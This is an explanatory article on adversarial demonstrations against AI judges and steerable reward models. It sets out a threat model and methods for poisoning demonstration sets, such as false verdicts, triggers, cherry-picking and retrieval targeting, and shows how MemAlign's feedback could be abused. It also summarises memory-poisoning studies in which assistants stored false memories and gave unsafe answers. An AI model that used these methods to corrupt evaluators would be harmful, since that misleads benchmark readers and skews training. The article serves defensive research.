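# Adversarial demonstrations against steerable reward models and AI judges

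## Evaluators that learn from examples in their input

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Developers use evaluators instead of human graders to rank chatbots, screen out unsafe text, and supply the feedback from which new models learn. Many evaluators can learn a standard of judgment from worked examples, called demonstrations. A developer puts a few cases in the evaluator's input, each with the verdict it should receive, and the evaluator extends the pattern to the next case. An adversarial demonstration is one that someone has written, altered or selected to push later verdicts toward the ones they want. How much power this gives an attacker depends on how evaluators turn text into verdicts and how much the demonstrations change those verdicts.

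### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a number. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, describe the usual construction. The model reads a prompt x followed by a response y, and a final layer converts its internal representation of that text into a single score, r(x, y). The training data come from people who look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Nobody tells the model what score a response deserves. Training fits the scores to the choices, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

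P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters. The penalty during training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. In the second case, the training step lowers A's score relative to B's.

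A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade samples. It needs no special training because the prompt describes the task in ordinary language. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context. Given one sample, the judge gives an absolute verdict, such as a mark out of ten or an accept or reject. Given two, it picks the better one, and given more, it ranks them. The context can include instructions, a rubric (written grading criteria), earlier conversation and demonstrations.

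### Where the verdicts go

The outputs of these judges are most visible in benchmark scores. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots, and experts labelled all 4,496 answers by whether they upheld the right in question. The team then built a judge to reproduce the experts' labels, prompting it both with and without examples. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, was 89.8%. Anyone testing a fifth chatbot can now run the judge instead of hiring experts, and the judge's labels will then determine the published score.

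Other verdicts never reach a reader. A judge can act as a filter, accepting or rejecting a draft reply before a customer sees it, or a document before it enters a training set. It can also replace the human annotators described above, marking the better of two responses to provide training data for a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes a response, the evaluator scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A run of bad verdicts in training therefore changes the model, rather than just misreporting its performance as a bad benchmark verdict would. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this point about cultural bias in *Jury Duty*, noting that a bias in today's judge becomes a bias in the metric for the next round of training.

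### A judge prompt with four examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its input without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. In the made-up prompt below, a judge uses this ability to check draft replies for an online pharmacy.

```
You check draft replies for a pharmacy's website. Decide whether
each draft may go out. Answer with one word: ACCEPT or REJECT.

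Example 1
Question: How many ibuprofen tablets can I take in a day?
Draft: For most adults the limit is six 200 mg tablets in 24 hours.
Verdict: REJECT

Example 2
Question: Can I take paracetamol with my blood pressure pills?
Draft: That depends on the pills. Please ask our pharmacist, who
can check your record.
Verdict: ACCEPT

Example 3
Question: My son is six. How much cough syrup should he have?
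Draft: It depends on the product and his weight. Our pharmacist
can tell you by phone.
Verdict: ACCEPT

Example 4
Question: What is the usual dose of cetirizine for hay fever?
Draft: Adults usually take one 10 mg tablet once a day.
Verdict: REJECT

Now decide this case.
Question: How much vitamin D should I take in winter?
Draft: Most adults need about 10 micrograms a day.
Verdict:
```

The instructions don't mention doses, so a judge that saw only the instructions would probably accept the vitamin D reply, which is accurate and answers the question. But the four examples show that this pharmacy rejects any draft that names a dose, even a correct one, and accepts drafts that send the customer to a pharmacist. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the model scores how well each possible verdict continues the whole text, including the examples, and returns the verdict with the highest score.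 If the developer deletes the examples, the input no longer contains the pharmacy's standard for doses.

The verdicts in the four examples also fit rules the developer did not intend, such as a rule against drafts that don't mention the pharmacist, or even one against short drafts. The developer therefore cannot be sure which rule the model has learned.

Real prompts have the same structure but different fields. The judge's prompt in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) contains one or four examples, each with a question, the true answer, a generated answer and a yes-or-no verdict. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024), Song, Zheng and colleagues gave each example a rating from 1 to 10 and a written reason. Researchers call one example a shot, so the pharmacy prompt is four-shot, and a prompt with no examples is zero-shot. "Few-shot" means a handful of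 examples, and "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds.

### Fixed standards and supplied standards

An ordinary reward model applies a single standard, learned from annotators' preferences and encoded in its weights during training. A given response to a given prompt gets the same score for every user. To change the standard, the developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model. Hong and colleagues call such models static.

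A static evaluator is a function J(x, y) of the prompt and the response. A steerable evaluator is a function J(x, y | C), where C is the demonstration set, meaning all the examples the evaluator sees when it gives that verdict. Its weights are also fixed, but its verdict can change between calls because C can change. Responses A and B scored 2 and 1 above. Given examples from a reader who likes brief answers, a steerable reward model might instead score them 1 and 2, which would lower the probability that A wins from 0.73 to 0.27. Steerability is how far verdicts change to match a standard supplied in the input. Prompted judges are already somewhat steerable through in-context learning. Reward models usually have to learn steerability, and Hong and colleagues trained one, ICRM, to read demonstrations for this purpose.

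Developers want steerable evaluators mainly because people disagree about what a good response is. Lee and colleagues asked five American and five mainland Chinese annotators to rate 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on questions of taste and appropriateness. Ratings were consistent within each group but unrelated or slightly opposed between the groups (a correlation of −0.12), with an average gap of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. No single standard can satisfy both groups, and a reward model trained on their pooled choices would satisfy whichever group supplied more of the data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to shared reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* and explain why training a separate model for each user doesn't solve the problem. New users and new feedback keep arriving, retraining is expensive, and a model fitted to one person's few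 comparisons can easily overfit. Putting a user's comparisons in the evaluator's input avoids the retraining.

Specialised fields have a similar problem, since expert labels are scarce. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 samples with human marks, 20 as a source of examples for the judge and 10 to test it. On those 10, the judge's alignment with the human marks rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten samples are too few to estimate the size of that gain reliably, but the method required very few resources.

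Policies also differ and change. What counts as a correct refusal depends on the rules of the company that deploys the model, which is why *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes safety evaluation as policy-driven. Seven examples raised a small, 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety cases from 84.2% to 91.7%. A rubric did better, at 95.3%, so examples may not be the best way to convey a policy that a developer can write down.

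Evaluators do not always follow the information they are given. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), information about a user's values or preferred style improved reward models' accuracy by about 12%, but none exceeded 75%, even though the pairs were chosen so that the full information determined the right answer. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to use a person's past comparisons, then reversed the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in selected examples but did not change the texts. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, although the reversed labels described a person with the opposite tastes. The models did use the examples, since on one dataset training accuracy was 48% without them and 97% with them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the texts, such as which topics the person had asked about before. The reversal was a diagnostic,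 not an attack. An attacker might achieve little against models like these by flipping labels and more by changing which texts appear, but the experiment did not test changes to the texts.

### Whether more examples make better judges

Once models could read long inputs, researchers asked whether a judge would improve with a hundred examples instead of four. In an early attempt in 2024, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate LLaMA3-70B's answers to school mathematics problems. Without examples the ratings were unstable, and nearly half of them differed between two versions of the evaluation. The team then took 200 answers and added randomly drawn examples to the prompt, repeatedly doubling the number up to 128. Agreement between repeated evaluations rose with the number of examples. It hardly rose when the added examples contained only questions and answers, so the benefit came from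 including evaluations.

Song and colleagues also reported that the quality of the evaluations improved, but the evidence is thin. The model had produced the example evaluations itself, without seeing any examples, and GPT-4o, not a human, decided whether the new evaluations were better than the old ones. A judge that sees a hundred of its own past verdicts is likely to become more consistent, but it may still repeat the same mistakes.

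Newer and broader work that compares judges with people finds much less benefit from examples. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges, including versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. They took three human labels for each item, replaced one with the judge's label, and passed the judge if agreement among the three fell by no more than a small margin. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed in 35.3% when given five examples and 37.3% when given none. When the team varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five of the datasets, most results changed little after the first three to five. Adding examples also takes more computation. For the 4-billion-parameter judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested, seven examples added 4.5 points of accuracy across all categories but took about eight times the computation, while letting the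 model reason before answering added 10.5 points for less than twice the computation.

The two sets of results are compatible, since one concerns agreement with the judge's own earlier verdicts and the other agreement with people. All the examples in these experiments were honest, so the results don't measure what an adversary could do. A flat average also doesn't show how much influence examples have. In the study by Omar and colleagues, five examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 65% to 80% and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 41% to 29%. On a dataset about loneliness, the examples moved all eleven text judges closer to the human labels, in one case raising agreement within the trio from 0.32 to 0.59. Human annotators agreed with one another at 0.90 on that dataset, so every judge still failed and the pass rate did not change.

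## What makes a demonstration adversarial, and how it gets in

The pharmacy's judge got its rule about doses from four examples, not from its instructions. Someone who can change those examples can try to change the rule without editing the instructions.

The attacker in this threat model controls some or all of the demonstration set C. They cannot change the evaluator's weights, edit its rubric or write the candidate. Hiding the sentence "accept this draft" in a draft is a different attack, because the attacker must control the candidate.

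The attacker wants verdicts that depart from those an honest C would give. But there is no single honest C. A pharmacist who labels a random sample of drafts could end up with many different demonstration sets, and the verdict on a borderline draft may depend on which one the judge sees. The baseline is therefore a probability:

p_honest = probability that J(x, y | C) is ACCEPT when an honest process supplies C

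p_attack = the same probability after the attacker has interfered with C

effect of the attack = p_attack − p_honest

Suppose the attacker wants the judge to accept drafts that name a dose. The judge accepts 4% of them when it is given honest examples and 60% when it is given the attacker's examples. The attack success rate is 60%, and the attack accounts for 56 percentage points of it. If a worse judge accepted 40% of these drafts with honest examples, the same success rate would reflect an effect of only 20 points.

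Whether a demonstration is adversarial depends on how it got into the set and why someone put it there. Its text doesn't have to be wrong. A random draw could, by luck, produce the same set an attacker would have chosen, but those demonstrations would not be adversarial.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to inflate all scores. For example, a company that sells a chatbot gains if the customer's judge becomes lenient and more replies reach the passing score of seven out of ten. This works only where the judge gives absolute scores, since raising both scores in a comparison equally leaves the gap between them unchanged.

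An attack that flips verdicts only on a chosen subject is harder to notice. A supplement maker might want the pharmacy's judge to accept any draft that recommends its vitamins and to judge all other drafts normally. If one draft in a hundred mentions those vitamins, the overall acceptance rate can move by at most one percentage point, even if the attack succeeds every time.

An attacker can also try to block good candidates. A rival might want the judge to reject drafts that correctly send customers to a pharmacist. If the judge were filtering live replies, the pharmacy would soon notice that customers were getting no reply. In reinforcement learning, the damage could be less obvious, because the model would keep training and learn to avoid the responses the judge had wrongly marked down.

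### Ways to change a demonstration set

An attacker can change the case or the verdict in a single demonstration, or change which demonstrations are in the set or what order they appear in. In the table's examples, the attacker wants the pharmacy's judge to accept drafts that name a dose.

| Method | What the attacker does | Would checking each example on its own reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | Changes the verdict on the ibuprofen draft from REJECT to ACCEPT | Yes, if the checker knows the pharmacy's rule |
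| Hidden trigger | Adds a brand name to every accepted draft and to no rejected one | Probably not, since every verdict is still correct |
| Altered text | Adds a rude remark to the rejected cetirizine draft, so that rudeness seems to explain the verdict | Only by comparison with the original |
| Cherry-picking | Fills the set with genuine rejections in which the dose was also wrong | No |
| Reordering | Moves the two accepted drafts to the end, next to the new case | No |
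| Omission | Deletes both drafts that name a dose | No |

A demonstration is poisoned if it has a false verdict, a trigger or altered text, whereas a cherry-picked demonstration is genuine and has the right verdict. Reordering or omitting demonstrations doesn't change the ones that remain, so to detect this a checker has to examine the whole set or compare it with an earlier copy.

Triggers fit the threat model less well than the other methods, because a trigger has no effect until it appears in a candidate and this attacker does not write candidates. The attacker can still choose a phrase that will appear anyway, such as the name of a popular product. Someone who can also submit candidates could use a phrase that nobody else would write, which would be much harder to find by testing, but the definition does not give the attacker that access.

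### Cases that test the definition

An honest user can have unusual preferences. Suppose a reader gives a steerable reward model ten examples in which a one-line answer beats a full one. The resulting scores differ from most people's but match this reader's taste, as the developer intended when making the model steerable. The baseline for honest examples therefore has to be the preferences of the person the verdicts serve. The same ten examples would distort the verdicts if a developer added them to a set used for everyone. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges with stored records can carry one user's standards into other contexts. If the reader submitted the examples to affect other people's verdicts, it was an attack, and if not, it was the developer's mistake.

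Annotators can make a judge worse without meaning to. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues adapted nine judges to experts' grades on 50 notebooks (documents that combine code and notes) written by an AI assistant. The experts disagreed with one another most about how well the notebooks explored their data. On that dimension, the average gap between judge and expert grew by 0.13 points on a three-point scale, though the change was within the range of chance. The team suspects that the experts' disagreement may have hurt the judge. Even if it did, this was not an attack, because the definition requires someone who wants the verdicts to change. The verdicts alone could not show whether labels were careless or malicious.

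Demonstrations can be adversarial even when the developer who chose them had every right to edit C. Suppose a company has a large pool of correctly labelled examples and uses the eight that give its own chatbot the highest score. The company misleads only itself if it keeps the score private, but readers of a published score will assume that it chose the examples without looking at the result. Measured against that assumption, the company is cherry-picking. Access controls can't prevent this, because the attacker owns the judge.

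Finally, a model's own outputs can become examples, as they did when Song and colleagues filled a judge's prompt with evaluations it had written earlier. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar loop in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps. Each agent started with some misleading entries in its memory and answered three related questions, and the system stored every answer for the next round. With the model Llama-3.3-70B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 82% in the first round to 81% in the third. When a simulated user also praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones, the share rose from 83% to 90%. In tasks that involved tools, it rose even without the feedback, from 82% to 92% for GPT-4o. The agents were not judges, but a judge that learns from its own verdicts has the same kind of loop. The loop becomes an attack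 if somebody plants the first bad entry or supplies the biased feedback in order to steer later outputs.

### How feedback reaches a judge in MemAlign

In the pharmacy example, a developer typed the demonstrations into the prompt. Larger systems collect them automatically, so more people can influence them. Databricks, a data and AI company, built one such system, MemAlign, and released it in MLflow, an open-source platform for recording and evaluating AI applications. MLflow now uses MemAlign by default when a developer asks it to align a judge with human feedback, according to Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*. The process applies to custom and built-in judges, including a judge of safety.

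Every example begins as a trace, MLflow's record of one run of an application. For the pharmacy, a trace would hold a customer's question and the chatbot's draft reply, so customers write part of each potential example. An outsider who wants particular text in the store can ask the chatbot a question, but an expert still has to review that trace and give it a verdict.

The expert then logs the verdict, preferably with a written reason. MLflow's *Feedback Collection* explains that the web interface attaches the expert's user information as the source. When feedback is submitted through code, the caller fills in the source. The sample code in MLflow's *Judge Alignment* sets the source type to "HUMAN" and the identifier to "ground_truth_dataset". The word "HUMAN" in a record therefore doesn't prove that a person reviewed the case.

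The source type "HUMAN" also covers members of the public. MLflow's *Collect User Feedback* uses it for a thumbs up or down from an application's user. A sample application in Microsoft's *Collect user feedback* takes the user's identifier from the incoming request and logs it as the source. These ratings do not automatically reach a judge, because MemAlign needs feedback with the same name as the judge and Microsoft's sample stores its ratings under the name "user_feedback". But if a developer gave public ratings the judge's name, the sample code in MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* would include them, because it selects traces by the name of the feedback and does not check the author. Developers can add a check on the author, but it will be only as reliable as the recorded source.

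The server's permissions should limit who can log a verdict. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes an optional login, under which users can by default read other people's experiments (collections of related traces) but not change them. Three flaws weakened these controls:

- With the login switched on, any logged-in user could add assessments to traces, even in experiments they had no permission to see, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-15381 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. GitLab's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026) gives the affected versions as all those up to 3.8.1, and in May 2026 it still listed no fix.
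- In some set-ups of version 3.9.0 and earlier, people with no login at all could insert traces over the internet. Version 3.10.0 fixed this, as OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) records.
- Before version 3.14.0, any logged-in user could read, change or delete other teams' traces, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8147* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

These records matter here because MemAlign builds its examples from traces and assessments, although none of the records mentions judges. Databricks' current instructions require version 3.14.0 or later, which is outside the affected range in all three records.

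Once enough feedback has accumulated (Databricks recommends at least ten traces, and preferably 50 to 100), a developer runs the alignment step. A language model turns the feedback into general guidelines, for example that a judge should assess safety by intent and not only by language. MLflow appends all the guidelines to the judge's instructions for every case. Databricks' *MemAlign* announcement recommends written feedback because one comment can state a rule that would otherwise take dozens of contrasting examples to teach. An attacker would benefit in the same way, since a single comment such as "a draft may name a dose if it recommends our own brand" could become an instruction for every case.

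MemAlign's alignment step weakens the threat model's assumption that the attacker cannot edit the rubric, because anyone whose feedback enters that step has a chance of adding a rule to the judge's instructions. The developer can print and read the new instructions, so the attacker risks being noticed.

MemAlign also keeps individual examples, particularly difficult cases that the judge got wrong. If the judge accepts a good draft and an attacker logs a rejection, the false verdict can look like a correction of the judge's mistake. The system may then be more likely to keep the attacker's example than an honest one that confirms the judge's verdict.

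When a new case arrives, MemAlign retrieves the most relevant stored examples, five by default, and adds them to the judge's input. It finds them with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An attacker can prepare for this step by writing an example that resembles the cases they want to influence. One poisoned example in a store of 50 is 2% of the total, but 20% of the examples in the judge's input if MemAlign retrieves it. Five close variants could fill every place. MemAlign might never retrieve them for unrelated cases, so retrieval suits an attacker who wants to flip verdicts on one subject better than one who wants to inflate every score.

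Even honest feedback can change a judge's scores substantially. Nosov and colleagues used MemAlign on their 50 notebooks and tested each judge on notebooks that had not contributed to its feedback. For the handling of missing data, the average gap between judge and expert fell from 0.47 points to 0.05, but it did not fall at all when the judge had the guidelines without the individual examples. For the use of MLflow to log results, the guidelines alone raised the gap from 0.06 to 0.40. Since competent experts' feedback could produce guidelines that made an accurate judge much worse, a hostile contributor might be able to do the same, though the experiment did not include one.

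The developer then registers the aligned judge for production. If the server has login enabled, this requires permission to update the experiment. The judge's verdicts can then affect other systems. In an MLflow example, experts calibrate a judge, and an optimizer then tries different instructions for an agent and keeps the version that passes the most evaluations. Someone who had gained control of that judge would help choose the agent's instructions.

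Developers can also select traces they no longer trust and have MemAlign delete the knowledge it drew from them. This can undo an attack, but an attacker could also exploit it. MLflow's sample code finds the traces to forget by looking for the tag "outdated", so an attacker who could put that tag on honest traces could cause the developer to delete what the judge learned from them.

### Other places where examples come from

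Public preference datasets, which record people's choices between pairs of responses, are a convenient source of demonstrations. To test MemAlign, Databricks took 50 training examples from each of several public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preferences. The original annotators, the maintainers, and anyone who publishes a modified copy can influence such examples. A developer who needs only a few dozen examples could read them all, but that would not reveal whether someone had removed others before the download.

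In a preference history, by contrast, the user supplies the verdicts and the evaluator applies them to that same user, so people who falsify their own histories mostly get worse answers themselves. The risk to others grows if the developer pools histories, or if an outsider gets into someone's account. The user also did not write the responses they compared, so whoever supplied those texts has a small influence on C even if every click was sincere. The label reversals by Wang and colleagues suggest that some reward models depend more on the texts than on the clicks.

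Some judges build up their own examples. You et al. call this experience memory: structured knowledge from past evaluations that a judge uses in later cases. One system in their survey keeps a pool of cases in which a model did badly and draws on it in later fact-checking audits. Another adds to a collection of critique templates whenever a critique leads to a successful correction. Few judges do this yet, and most systems keep only a short record within a single evaluation. They also note that memory can carry a judge's mistakes from one case to the next.

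Experience memory weakens the separation between the candidate and the demonstrations, because the judge may store candidates it has evaluated. Someone who can submit candidates but has no access to C could write one in the hope that the judge will store it and apply the lesson to other people's work.

### Evidence from poisoned agent memory

Researchers have tested on AI assistants whether outsiders can get text into a store of this kind. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who controlled only a document, such as a web page, that the user asked the assistant to process. The attacker could not read or write the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations. Instructions in the document led the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink.

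The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. To get the memory stored, the team had one language model propose wordings and another explain why each one failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. To get it retrieved, they rewrote each memory so that its embedding was closer to those of questions the user was likely to ask.

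GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant: of the 200 attempts that aimed to change how it used tools, 15 succeeded. In tests of the whole sequence, with a separate program managing the memory, the assistants behaved as the attacker intended in 41% to 74% of conversations, depending on the model.

Xie and colleagues started with bad entries already in memory and tested their effect. Most of the misleading entries were largely accurate but left out a caveat or overstated a conclusion, such as a note that a medicine relieves headaches with no mention of who should not take it. They mixed these entries with correct ones and asked the agents 108 questions on subjects such as health and finance. In the first round, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 89% of the questions and Qwen3-235B to 77%. Agents without access to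 the memory were considerably safer, so the unsafe answers were not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

Neither study attacked a judge, and the results carry over only in part. Pulipaka and colleagues' assistants could store a memory as soon as they had read a document, whereas MemAlign learns nothing until someone logs feedback and a developer runs the alignment step. Their near-perfect storage rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a poisoned example would enter MemAlign. The retrieval method is more likely to transfer, because MemAlign also selects stored text by similarity. Xie and colleagues' result is relevant to altered demonstrations, since one with a missing caveat would be as hard to spot as their memory entries. But their agents read the entries as advice about the world, while a judge reads demonstrations as a standard to apply, so it may follow them more closely or less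 closely than the agents did.

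## Reward models trained to follow their examples

The agents in those memory studies had no special training in following stored text, whereas Hong and colleagues trained ICRM (Variational In-Context Reward Modeling) to follow its demonstrations. Their experiments measure how much the demonstrations control the verdicts. They present this control as a feature and did not test attacks, but several of their tests altered the demonstrations in ways an attacker might.

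### Utility, confidence and the Beta distribution

An ICRM demonstration is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The model's input lists N demonstrations, then a new prompt and one response to score. To compare two responses, a developer runs the model once for each, with the same demonstrations. The input contains no instructions, so the developer can convey the standard they want only through the demonstrations.

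An ordinary reward model has one output, the score r. ICRM has two: a utility u, which plays the role of r, and a confidence s, which represents how much evidence the model has. If a person chose response w and rejected response l, the outputs combine like this:

μ = σ(u_w − u_l)

τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1, where softplus(s) = ln(1 + e^s)

μ follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it is the predicted probability that a person would choose w. Softplus is always positive, which keeps τ above 1.

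ICRM treats the probability of choosing w as uncertain. Call its unknown true value z. The model describes its belief about z with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1:

z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

This curve has mean μ and narrows as τ grows. If μ is 0.73 and τ is 4, the standard deviation is about 0.20, so values of z from about 0.5 to 0.9 are all plausible. Raising τ to 40 with the same μ reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07. Statisticians call such a curve a posterior because it represents a belief after the evidence, and they call the belief before the evidence a prior.

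When the model compares two responses, μ alone determines the winner. A low τ does not block the verdict unless the developer adds a rule, such as sending uncertain cases to a person. Even that rule might miss an attack, because hostile examples that agree with one another could look like strong evidence. The experiments did not test how τ changes when the examples are hostile.

### What the training loss limits

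For each comparison in the training data, ICRM minimises this loss:

loss = −E[ln z] + λ(N) × KL(posterior ‖ prior), where λ(N) = λ / N

The term −E[ln z] is the average of −ln z over the Beta curve. It is small when the curve lies close to 1, which means the model gave the person's choice a high probability. It equals ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ), where ψ is the digamma function. The KL divergence measures how far the Beta curve is from the prior. Hong and colleagues use Beta(1, 1) as the prior, which makes every value of z equally likely, so the KL term penalises confidence. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and dividing it by N makes the penalty smaller when the input contains more demonstrations.

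The table works out the loss for three possible beliefs when λ = 0.1 and N = 1.

| Belief about z | μ | −E[ln z] | KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 0.24 |
| Beta(101, 1) | 0.990 | 0.01 | 3.63 | 0.37 |

The most confident belief fits the person's choice best but has a higher loss than Beta(11, 1). An ordinary reward model has no such turning point. Its penalty, −ln μ, keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so training can push the gap up indefinitely. Hong and colleagues prove that the ICRM loss has exactly one minimum. For the flat prior, it lies at:

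μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ* = 2 + N/λ

With λ = 0.1, the best value of μ is 11/12 (about 0.917) for one demonstration and 81/82 (about 0.988) for eight. Someone who started from the flat prior would reach these beliefs after watching w win 10 and 80 times in a row, respectively. The corresponding utility gaps are about 2.4 and 4.4.

This optimum moderates the model only during training, when the penalty λ(N) applies. Once the weights are fixed, nothing in the formula limits how far u_w − u_l can move when someone replaces one demonstration. The formula also doesn't favour the correct response. If eight hostile examples lead the model to treat the worse response as fitting the standard, it could give that response a probability of 0.988. The proof also assumes that training can set μ and τ freely for each comparison. A real network has to fit all its comparisons with one set of weights,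 so its outputs can fall on either side of the optimum.

### How far the demonstrations move the verdicts

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 1 to 16 demonstrations per comparison, and tested it with up to 64. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs about chat, safety, code and mathematics, average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model, which applies a fixed standard, scored 70.2% with no demonstrations, so on this benchmark the demonstrations mostly helped ICRM reach the accuracy of an ordinary model. The ordinary model, which was not trained to use demonstrations, fell to 67.8% when its input contained 64 of them.

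With one demonstration, accuracy on the safety pairs depended heavily on which one the team drew. It averaged 85.6% over four random draws, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points, compared with 0.9 points for two demonstrations. Every label in these draws was correct. Someone who could choose the demonstration and test the result should be able to lower accuracy at least as much as an unlucky draw.

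In a harsher test, the team took pairs from two datasets about safety, honesty and helpfulness and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the demonstrations. The share of verdicts that matched the reversed preferences rose with the number of demonstrations and reached 89%, even though the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. An attacker with complete control of C could therefore overturn most verdicts in this setting with false labels alone.

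An attacker may not need false labels to bias a reward model, only control over the mix of correctly labelled examples. RM-Bench's safety pairs include harmless requests, which a model should answer, and dangerous ones, which it should refuse. Hong and colleagues mixed genuine demonstrations of both kinds in five proportions, ranging from only dangerous requests to only harmless ones. As the share of harmless requests rose, ICRM became more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on dangerous ones. How much harm this does depends on the underlying model, since with Qwen3-4B some mixtures gave high accuracy on both kinds.

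A reward model's dependence on its demonstrations can also affect the models it is used to train. Hong and colleagues used ICRM to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, giving it eight demonstrations that each paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems on the MATH500 test, up from 37.2% before training. Training with rewards based on an answer key gave 50.4%, and training with an ordinary reward model gave 51.4%. The eight demonstrations therefore defined the goal of the whole training run, although none of them contained the problems the model was training on. Nobody has reported what would happen if the eight demonstrations were adversarial.

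The reward in that experiment was softplus(s) × u, so the confidence output also affected training. A response with a utility of 2 and a confidence factor of 1 gets a reward of 2, while one with a utility of 1.5 and a confidence factor of 2 gets a reward of 3. An attacker might therefore change which response gets the higher reward by changing the model's confidence, without changing the order of the utilities.

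### Calibration and the influence of a minority

An attacker will often control only part of C. Hong and colleagues tested what happens in between full and no control by reversing a fraction r of the labels. The demonstrations came from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and the new cases were moral dilemmas written by people. A perfectly calibrated evaluator, in their sense, follows the reversed preference in a share r of its verdicts. They measured the average distance from this ideal over eleven values of r, from 0 to 1:

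calibration error = average of |share of verdicts that follow the reversed preference − r|

ICRM's error was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64. An evaluator that always sided with the majority of its examples would have an error of about 0.18. ICRM also followed the mixture more closely than a prompted Qwen3-4B judge at every number of demonstrations from 8 to 64. Safety examples changed ICRM's verdicts on moral dilemmas, so an attacker's examples don't have to resemble the cases they are meant to influence.

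Suppose an attacker reverses two of eight demonstrations. A calibrated evaluator should change about a quarter of its verdicts, although the average error of 0.099 is about ten percentage points, so 15% or 35% would be unsurprising. An evaluator that followed the majority of the examples would change none. Good calibration is therefore a weakness for a developer worried about a few bad labels, because each additional example the attacker reverses changes some more verdicts.

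Once the attacker has altered most of the examples, a calibrated evaluator limits the damage better than the majority rule. With six of eight examples altered, the attacker would get every verdict under the majority rule, but only about three-quarters from a calibrated evaluator. A developer who expects small intrusions should prefer the majority rule, though it also ignores honest minorities. If a quarter of a pharmacy's examples come from customers who want more detail, a calibrated evaluator would give their view some weight.

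The team reversed labels without targeting particular cases, and reported only that a quarter of all verdicts changed. The share could be different among the verdicts an attacker cares about. Some of the changed verdicts were presumably close calls, which are easier to reverse. Reversing two labels might or might not be enough for an attacker who wants one specific draft accepted.

The number of swapped labels matters as much as the fraction. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes the equivalent experiment on ordinary reward models, with labels swapped at random in the training data. Halving the average score gap between good and bad responses required swapping about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Those fractions amount to thousands of labels in a large training set, while 25% of a set of eight demonstrations is only two labels.

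ICRM's sensitivity to labels seems to come from its loss. Hong and colleagues trained a version of ICRM on the same data and in the same format, but with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With 32 demonstrations, its calibration error was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for full ICRM. An evaluator that followed the reversed preference half the time, regardless of its examples, would score about 0.27. The version with the ordinary loss may therefore have hardly responded to the mixture of examples, much as Wang and colleagues' models hardly responded to reversals. Removing only the KL term from ICRM gave an error of 0.25. This term, which tempers confidence during training, apparently also makes the trained model follow the reversed preference in proportion to its share of the examples.

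### Robustness tests on other personalised reward models

Several other teams have built reward models that infer a standard from a few choices. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one on more than a million synthetic preferences so that it could learn a new user's taste from a handful of labels. The robustness tests in this literature mostly measure what happens when users make random mistakes.

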